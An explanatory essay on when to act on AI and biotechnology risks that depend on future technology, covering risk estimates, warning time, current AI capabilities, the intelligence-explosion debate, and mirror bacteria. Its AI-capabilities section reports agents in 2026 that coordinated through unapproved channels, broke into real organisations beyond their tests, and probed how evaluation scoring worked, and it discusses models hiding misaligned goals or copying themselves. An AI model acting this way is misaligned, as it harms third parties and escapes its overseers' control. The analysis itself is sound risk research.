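# Risks from AI and biotechnology that depend on technology not yet developed, and when to act on them

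## What does it mean for a risk to depend on technology that does not yet exist?

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology could kill everyone on Earth or permanently ruin civilisation. Most of the scenarios that worry them involve something nobody has built yet, such as an AI system that outperforms people at almost every task, or a virus designed to wipe out humanity. Governments, companies and scientists can take precautions before a dangerous capability exists, but this takes money and attention that may be wasted if the capability never arrives. If they wait until the danger is obvious, they may not have enough time to deal with it.

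The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how close the capabilities are, and partly about what, if anything, follows logically just because a danger needs a technology that does not exist.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. A car theft harms one person, who recovers, while a genocide can end a people. An existential risk threatens humanity as a whole with extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of its prospects. Bostrom calls worldwide harms from which humanity could recover "endurable", such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. The nearest current term is catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover.

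A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom (2013) quotes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, illustrates the reason for drawing the line at recovery. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the gap between the two wars was much greater than the gap between peace and the 99% war, though most people think the opposite. He reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the war that kills everyone would prevent all the history that could still happen.

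*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", which puts events of mass suffering in a lesser class because some people survive them. Bostrom did write that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable and very serious. Whatever its moral weight, the distinction is useful for deciding when to act, because people can learn from a catastrophe they survive.

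### Why the largest estimates concern future technology

Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural disease for about 2,000 centuries, according to Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and that record is evidence about how dangerous they are. If natural hazards carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. So the natural risk per century is almost certainly far below 1%. No such record exists for dangers that people have only begun to create. Bostrom concluded in 2013 that most of the biggest existential risks seem to come from possible future breakthroughs, and he named advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) and machine intelligence.

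Ord gave numerical estimates of these risks in *The Precipice*. He discussed them in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published alongside the book.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
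| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not really think an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic could happen in the following year, though either could well happen within a hundred years. So in his view, the two largest entries in the table were risks from capabilities that did not yet exist. *Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay that disputes the one-in-six total, attributes roughly ten of that total's seventeen percentage points to AI.

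Ord presents these estimates as his own judgements, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary by a researcher working with Convergence Analysis, finds even that margin surprisingly narrow and suggests that uncertainty of orders of magnitude may be appropriate. An estimate of 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high, but at most ten times too low. Still, the ranking can hold despite large errors. The AI estimate would have to be a hundred times too high for the true risk to equal Ord's figure for nuclear war, and the estimate for engineered pandemics about thirty times too high.

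### The argument for waiting

A natural reply is that the machines and pathogens in question do not exist. The steps of this argument are as follows, where X is whatever capability the danger requires.

1. The harm cannot happen without X.
2. X does not exist.
3. Therefore, taking precautions now is premature.

People who are very worried about AI often agree that the danger depends on technology that does not yet exist. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Adler points out in his review that the book is not about today's AI systems, and that superintelligence will not kill everyone if progress tapers off before somebody builds it.

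The conclusion that precautions are premature does not follow from the premises. A forty-year-old cannot suffer poverty in old age until she is old, yet nobody would tell her that it is premature to start a pension. "Premature" means too early, and the premises contain no information about when precautions must start in order to work. The argument also needs the premise that people who wait until X exists, or is visibly close, will still have time to protect themselves.

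Bostrom argued in 2002 that the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, is "unworkable" for existential risks because nobody learns from an extinction. This is correct, but it does not rule out waiting for a warning and then acting before the disaster. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that as the technologies mature, there will probably be unmistakable signs of their power, and near misses that alert people to the danger. These warnings may not come early enough to prevent a disaster.

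### Two meanings of "contingent"

People often describe these dangers as contingent on future technology, and "contingent" can express two claims. One is that the harm requires a technology that does not yet exist. The other is that this technology might never be developed, so the harm might never occur.

A harm can depend on something that hasn't happened yet but probably will. Poverty in old age requires old age, for example, and most forty-year-olds will reach it. It can also be uncertain whether a technology will arrive when the harm doesn't depend on it. Nobody knows whether a pathogen engineered to kill everyone will ever exist, but a pandemic can kill on an enormous scale without one. Wiblin and colleagues, citing Ord's book, note that the influenza of 1918 killed 3 to 6% of the world's population. Doubt that the engineered pathogen will arrive is a reason to worry less about extinction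 from it, but not by itself a reason to worry less about catastrophic pandemics in general.

The confusion matters because a person can show that a risk requires technology X, which is usually easy, and then talk as though she had shown that X's arrival is doubtful, which takes evidence about X itself. People can also make the reverse mistake of treating evidence that X will arrive as evidence that it will do harm. Under Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, every important capability that is physically possible will be obtained if research and development do not stop. Even if this is true, it concerns only whether X will arrive, and X may be harmless in practice once it does.

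### Splitting the risk into two factors

A little probability theory keeps the two claims apart. Over any period, such as the next fifty years, the chance of catastrophe is the sum of two products:

P(catastrophe) = P(X arrives) × P(catastrophe, given X) + P(X does not arrive) × P(catastrophe, given no X)

Here P stands for "the probability that". If the harm truly requires X, then the probability of catastrophe without X is zero, and the second product vanishes. What remains is:

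P(catastrophe) = P(X arrives) × P(catastrophe, given X)

If a risk depends on technology that does not yet exist, the harm cannot happen without that technology. The probability of harm is therefore the probability that the technology arrives multiplied by the probability of harm if it does. Doubt about whether the technology will arrive lowers the first of these two probabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that technology X has a 60% chance of arriving within the period and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The risk is then 60% × 5% = 3%. If the chance of arrival is only half as high, the risk is 30% × 5% = 1.5%. A lower chance of arrival reduces the risk proportionally, but the risk is zero only if X is certain not to arrive within the period.

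Ord's estimate for AI has the same structure. He gave Wiblin and colleagues about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which multiply to his 10%. A reader who thinks the 50% is far too high and cuts it to 10%, while keeping the 20%, still gets 2%, or twenty times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. In a later interview with Wiblin, Ord expressed more doubt about how soon artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people in all areas) will arrive, and said it could easily be more than a decade away. He still argued for preparing now.

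In the formula, X has to mean the same thing in both factors. This requires a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which a given kind of harm becomes possible or much easier. Writers do not always give one. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* criticizes the term "unaligned AI" because it could cover a system that schemes to seize power, a well-meaning system that makes a terrible mistake, or an obedient system in the hands of a tyrant. These cases need different levels of ability and would have different odds of ending badly.

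Confident estimates that X will never arrive should also allow for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Bostrom makes this point about estimates of disaster, following work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, and it also applies to estimates of whether a technology will arrive. Suppose an argument puts the chance of X at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of X is 10%. The possibility of a mistake alone contributes 5% × 10% = 0.5%, five thousand times the original figure.

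The formula can also support waiting. If a precaution halves the chance of catastrophe given X, from 5% to 2.5%, it removes 1.5 percentage points of risk when X is 60% likely to arrive, but only 0.75 when X is 30% likely to arrive. The precaution costs the same either way, and acting early also gives up some option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. If X is unlikely enough to arrive, the precaution is not worth taking, but that conclusion depends on the sizes of the probabilities and costs, not merely on the fact that X does not yet exist.

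"Risk" here means a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists another technical sense, in which risk is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity, often counted in deaths. In that sense, a 1.5% chance of killing eight billion people is a risk of 120 million deaths. People who reason this way will find small probabilities of extinction much more pressing than those who look only at the percentage.

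### Lead time and warning time

Lead time is how long a safeguard takes to build, agree and put into force. Warning time is the time between a recognisable sign of a dangerous capability and the harm that capability makes possible. Waiting for a sign before starting on a safeguard is safe only if warning time is at least as long as lead time, a premise missing from the argument for waiting.

If safeguards take eight years to build and the warning sign comes three years before the harm becomes possible, people who start work when the sign appears will finish five years too late. If the safeguards took only two years, the same warning would leave a year to spare, and waiting for it would be reasonable.

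A safeguard can arrive too late even when the average warning is longer than the time needed to develop it. Suppose a safeguard takes eight years to develop, and the warning is equally likely to be four years or fourteen. The average warning is nine years, but half the time the safeguard arrives four years late.

In his 2002 discussion of nanotechnology, Bostrom judged that a destructive self-replicating machine would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, and he expected a period of vulnerability in between. That gap seems inherent in the technology. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point at which humanity loses its potential. For an asteroid on a collision course, that could be the last day on which anyone could have launched a mission to deflect it, even if the impact came years later.

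Ord's estimate of one in six for the century also includes his forecast that warnings will prompt people to do a fair amount about these risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if the world carried on mostly ignoring them, his estimate would be about one in three. Citing the lower figure as a reason to do nothing is therefore inconsistent, because that figure assumes people will act.

### State risks and step risks

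How much danger a year of waiting adds also depends on the kind of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, while a step risk comes from making a technological advance, however long the advance takes. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because without a way to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. It describes AI as perhaps the clearest step risk.

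Every year without protection from a state risk adds danger, but with a step risk, a year of inaction before the step does harm only if it uses up time that the safeguards will need. Delaying the technology is a separate decision from delaying the precautions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's figures to examine a delay in the technology and finds that postponing superintelligent AI by a year would lower total existential risk if the only other dangers are state risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. That list leaves out engineered pandemics, which rank second to AI in the table above.

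The case for waiting to act on a risk depends on which of the dangerous capabilities already exist, at least in part, how likely the missing ones are to arrive and how soon, and what early action would achieve that the same effort would not achieve later. The absence of a necessary technology does not by itself justify waiting.

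## Which capabilities behind the AI risks exist today?

To kill or permanently disempower humanity, an AI system would need to work for long stretches without help, and probably to break into other people's computers. It would need to copy itself and keep the copies running to survive attempts to switch it off. If its goals conflicted with those of its developers, it would have to hide this until they could no longer stop it. It would also have to out-plan everyone who resisted. Many writers expect AI to take over AI research, which could quickly produce the other abilities. In late 2026, some of these abilities exist, others exist in part, and superhuman planning appears to be missing.

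### Long autonomous work

The best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

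A 50% success rate is low for work that nobody checks. If a project consists of ten such tasks and the model has an independent 50% chance of completing each one correctly, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Even at 80% per task, it would succeed about one time in nine.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

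METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all the tasks in its original measure involved software engineering or research. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that ordinary work is much messier than these tasks. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest, and says the gap between forecasts and practice is growing. AI's capability for long autonomous work therefore exists for well-specified software tasks, but only partly for work in general.

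### Offensive cyber skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies a similar measure to hacking. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimates the length of the hacking exercises that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend too.

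AISI can no longer measure the upper limit of the best models' ability. Only six of its exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also caps the amount of text a model can process on each exercise, because without the cap models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

In a harder AISI test, a model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network and has to complete an attack. One of these attacks takes 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The networks were small and had no active defences, so these results don't show how the model would do against a well-defended company. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber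 ability, though OpenAI was judging its own product.

### The unauthorised attacks of 2026

AI agents, models that can take actions using software tools, also broke into real organisations in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

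Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three other organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April. Anthropic's chief executive later called for the industry to slow down, as The Indian Express recounts in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

These cases show that agents can break into working organisations, and that a developer may not know what its agents are doing. They are weaker evidence that AI systems seek power, because the companies were testing hacking ability and had already set the agents to attack something. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face case were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

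### Self-copying and deception

To copy itself, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model), find computers powerful enough to run them, pay for or steal the computing time, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. AISI released a benchmark called RepliBench in April 2025 to detect these skills as they emerge. The cyber results suggest that models have some of the skills needed to break into computer systems. Self-copying is still at most partly present, because a successful attack on an undefended network doesn't show that a model could fund itself or survive a determined search.

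Strategic deception means misleading overseers to pursue a goal they would not accept. Anthropic has written a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed that report in March. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used an unapproved channel and tried to learn how to satisfy the scorer. In the more demanding scenario that worries people, a system would behave well through months of testing and then act differently once it had the chance. Good behaviour in tests cannot rule this out, because a sufficiently skilled deceiver would also behave well in them. Strategic deception is probably the hardest of these capabilities to measure.

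### Automated AI research

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the models were improving 1.9 times as fast.

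In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. That finding is closer to METR's than it seems. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raised it to about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. METR also had newer data from models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September card already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

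METR's estimate has serious weaknesses. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster, so outsiders can't check much of the conclusion. Anthropic's staff reported that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls very little weight. Individual staff can write code much faster without the company's discoveries speeding up by the same amount.

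Fully automated AI research does not exist today. People still direct the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Superhuman planning

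The closest evidence on planning comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

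This is partly because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist picks a new research direction. Training a model to plan how to take power from governments would have the same problem, and the model could not rehearse a real attempt thousands of times. METR's tasks test judgement rather than political strategy, so they are only indirect evidence that this capability is absent.

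| Capability | Status in late 2026 | Evidence and main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long autonomous work | Present in software, partial elsewhere | METR: 50% horizon of at least 16 hours; ordinary work is messier |
| Offensive cyber skill | Present | AISI: complete attacks on simulated networks; these had no active defences |
| Copying and sustaining itself | Partial at most | Some break-in skills; little evidence on funding itself or surviving a search |
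| Strategic deception | Partial, very uncertain | Unapproved coordination in July; good behaviour in tests proves little |
| Automated AI research | Partial | METR: progress about twice as fast at Anthropic; people still direct the work |
| Superhuman planning | Apparently absent | METR: no useful test designs; only indirect evidence about planning |

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

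A sceptic can accept everything in this table and still object that hacking and coding are not the abilities that matter, because a system that can break into a company is far from one that can overpower humanity. The traditional argument is that AI would get from one to the other through an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still, until machines are far beyond human control.

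The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but challenges the claim that its intelligence will then keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, whereas in one of Bostrom's models it takes less than eighteen months. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, since rapid growth often levels off, as human population growth did after a famous 1960 model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

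He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad says the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

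Bottlenecks could also slow growth. If a process has ten steps that take equal time and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster. Some of the steps that are hard to speed up may be physical, such as building chip factories and generating electricity.

Finally, intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

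Thorstad thinks that the main defences of an explosion fail to answer these points. Bostrom models the speed of improvement as follows:

Rate of intelligence growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and cites the history of progress in computer hardware as support. Thorstad replies that chipmakers needed enormous increases in effort to achieve that progress, so recalcitrance was rising.

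### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this dispute into something people can measure. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their answer is that it depends on three quantities multiplied together:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

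If the product is above one, the acceleration sustains itself. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. The paper estimates it at about 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and estimates that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the product to exceed one, each additional point must make research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate is 9%.

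The 9% figure is too low because each improvement in algorithms leads to a smaller one. If researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient, AI capability rises by 0.065 points. That makes research about 0.6% more productive (0.065 × 9%), which eventually makes algorithms another 0.6% more efficient. The next round adds only about a third of a percent, and the effect dies away. At 15% per point, each round would add about as much as the last, and above 15% each would add more.

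This calculation weakens some of Thorstad's reasons. It already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which lowers the return to research, but the product can still exceed one if AI helps enough. It is also consistent with his point that exponential inputs yield linear gains, since each tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about the same 15 points to the index. But if every point makes research a fixed percentage more productive, those linear gains produce exponential growth in research productivity.

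Bottlenecks are still a serious reason to doubt that AI will keep speeding up AI research. Researchers need computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far AI labour can substitute for it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive. AI might also speed up only those parts of research where results are easy to check. Progress could also surge and then stall as improvements reach their limits. For example, a program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double in speed, however capable the system improving it. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of important bottlenecks over the following twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

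The 9% figure is uncertain because it comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising, which would bring a self-sustaining acceleration closer. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher than 15%. Two of these researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

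METR's doubling at Anthropic does not settle the question either. It covers about a year, and as Thorstad objected to earlier arguments, fast growth at one point on a curve is little evidence that it will continue across several orders of magnitude. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to show that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplifying progress can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. If so, people who wait for a visible acceleration may have less warning than they expect.

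### Danger without an explosion

Some arguments for existential risk from AI do not assume an intelligence explosion. Thorstad welcomes these arguments but thinks they need more support. If AI improves slowly, competitors and governments have more time to react, so it is harder for one system to gain control of the world. If dangerous AI is decades away, later generations will know more about it and may be better placed to act. The speed of recent progress weakens this second point, though it does not show that extremely powerful AI is close.

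Thorstad's strongest point is that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Anyone who argues that AI could cause one through hacking, money and persuasion therefore has to explain how. The break-ins of 2026 do not show this. They are much better evidence for a possible catastrophic risk, because an attack on hospitals or power grids could do enormous harm without any intelligence explosion.

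## Which capabilities behind the biotechnology risks exist today?

A biological catastrophe could start with a known disease that somebody recreates or makes worse, or with an organism unlike anything in nature. Scientists can already recreate some viruses from their genetic sequences. Nobody can reliably predict which changes would turn a pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) into a worse pandemic threat. Scientists have used AI to design complete, working viruses, but these infect bacteria rather than people. Biologists have also described a more alarming organism, a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules, but nobody has built one.

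### Recreating known pathogens

Scientists can already make a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a procedure called reverse genetics. The risk therefore depends on how many people can carry it out. The procedure takes practical skills that are hard to learn from a text, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Leading AI models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so some researchers worry that the models could help untrained people learn these skills.

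*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, with a harmless virus. They got no technical instructions and had to work out which supplies they needed. The models ran without their developers' safety filters.

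The main test was whether people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and succeeded about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

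Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Somebody with a 10% chance of success without AI would have about a 14% chance with it, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn beginners into competent virologists within weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbots gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

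The trial also tested only beginners, who may not notice when a model is wrong. The same model might help a trained biologist more, because she can discard the bad answers. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone who completed all the tasks would still be far from able to make a dangerous virus without help.

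Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026, so the main evidence about them comes from their developers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's capability threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its finding of uplift is compatible with the trial, because Hong and colleagues did not test well-resourced groups.

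### Making pathogens worse

Biologists have been able to move genes from one organism into another since the 1970s. To make a pathogen more dangerous, they would also need to know which changes to make. Knowing this is difficult because genes work together, and a single mutation can stop even a very simple virus from functioning.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, found that AI tools might predict a few specific features related to how severe a disease is. They could not accurately predict how a pathogen causes disease or how easily it spreads, largely because the data to train them on do not exist. AI could already design toxins, some of which might get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so the harm would probably stay local,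 according to the report.

Somebody also has to turn a design on a computer into a physical microbe. The National Academies committee concluded that AI does not necessarily make this easier, though automated laboratories might in future. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* adds that nobody can know whether an AI-generated design is useful until someone has made and tested it. Checks on DNA orders are a valuable safeguard because the design has to be physically produced. However, the same report cites a warning from the US standards agency that current screening tools might miss dangerous sequences designed by AI.

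### Viruses designed by AI

The National Academies committee also found that no AI tool could design a virus from scratch. That finding soon needed qualifying, because in September 2025 a team announced the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *Science* as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

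King and colleagues used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They chose ΦX174, a very well-studied bacteriophage, as a template. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that this choice let them see how new the AI's changes were, and that the work was safe because bacteriophages do not infect people. Laboratory tests yielded 16 working viruses, which varied in how well they grew. The team found that the outer shell of one contained a component from a distant evolutionary relative.

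AI can therefore write a complete genome in which all the parts work together, at least for a very simple virus with a good template. A virus that could cause a pandemic would also have to evade the human immune system and spread between people, and the National Academies committee found that data on these traits were lacking. Still, the committee had advised the US government to assess the risk of bioweapons if AI models could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to multiply. The sixteen new bacteriophages, which appeared in the same year as this advice, arguably meet part of that description.

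### What a mirror organism would be

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala explains that a molecule with the wrong handedness does not fit the molecules it is supposed to work with, just as a left glove does not fit a right hand. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each.

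Someone would have to build such an organism, because evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules of existing life at once. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes one route, in which scientists learn to build an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts and then repeat the process with mirror-image parts. The table shows how far researchers have come.

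| Part or step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mirror DNA and RNA at least a thousand letters long | Made |
| Large working mirror proteins | Made |
| Enzymes that copy mirror genetic material | Made |
| Mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins) | Not made; even an ordinary synthetic ribosome is a major challenge |
| Ordinary bacterium built entirely from non-living parts | Not made |
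| Complete mirror genome and full set of mirror proteins | Not made |
| Living mirror bacterium | Does not exist |

Adamala and colleagues estimated in December 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments. The New Scientist feature *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts expect it to take 10 to 30 years. However, the geneticist George Church thinks that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work.

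### The warning of December 2024

As recently as 2019, biologists wanted to make mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting that year at which some thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite, partly because they might produce long-lasting drugs. John Glass, who attended, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there.

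Such specialists joined the discussion over the next few years, and many of the biologists changed their minds. Adamala, who had shared the first grant for the work, became lead author of the warning that 38 scientists published in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Most of the 38 had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major risk.

The argument that mirror bacteria are dangerous starts with the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut up, a step that normally precedes an immune response, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead survive and multiply until they killed their host. They might not need to be adapted to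 a particular species, so they could infect people, animals and plants.

Mirror bacteria might also thrive outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using nutrients of the wrong handedness, but Adamala and colleagues judge that many natural environments contain enough nutrients without handedness to sustain them. If the bacteria spread through soil and water, they could repeatedly expose people, livestock and crops to infection. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

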